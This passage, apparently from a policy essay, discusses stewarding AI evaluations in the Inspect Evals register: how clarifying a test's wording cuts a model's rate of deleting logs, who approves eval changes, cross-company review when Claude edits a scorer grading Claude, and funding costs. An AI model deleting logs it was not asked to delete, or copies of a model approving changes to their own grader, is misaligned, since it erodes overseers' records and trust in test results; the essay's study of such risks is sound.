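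Now suppose the coding agent also clarifies the instructions, changing "keep the disk tidy" to "delete temporary files only". Every automated test still passes, but the instructions no longer seem to permit deleting the logs, and the rate at which the model deletes them falls to 1%. An engineer might call this a better-written test, while a researcher might say it no longer measures anything interesting. Which view is right depends on what the test is for, and the person who wrote it may have left the field.

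In the *Inspect Evals* register, people make this decision. Whoever updates an entry vouches for one exact version of the code, and Inspect Evals advises them to consider producing new results if the update changes how the evaluation behaves. AI can help by running the old and new versions on ten models and listing every answer that changed. It could also recommend a decision, and might often be right. But if Claude edits a scorer that grades Claude, and another copy of Claude approves the edit, a rival company won't find the result very persuasive. For such changes, a steward could require reviews by models from two other companies and the signature of a person who works for none of the companies involved.

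Coding agents make a programme inside an existing fiscal sponsor a better starting point than a specialist nonprofit. If they halve the engineering needed for three tools, from three people to one and a half, the nonprofit's cost falls from £760,000 to £580,000 a year, more than two thirds of which goes on its office. The sponsored programme would cost about £333,000, including a technical lead and the sponsor's fee. The lead should understand evaluations well enough to know when to reject a repair that works, and the sponsor should agree in advance that its managers and donors cannot overrule that rejection.
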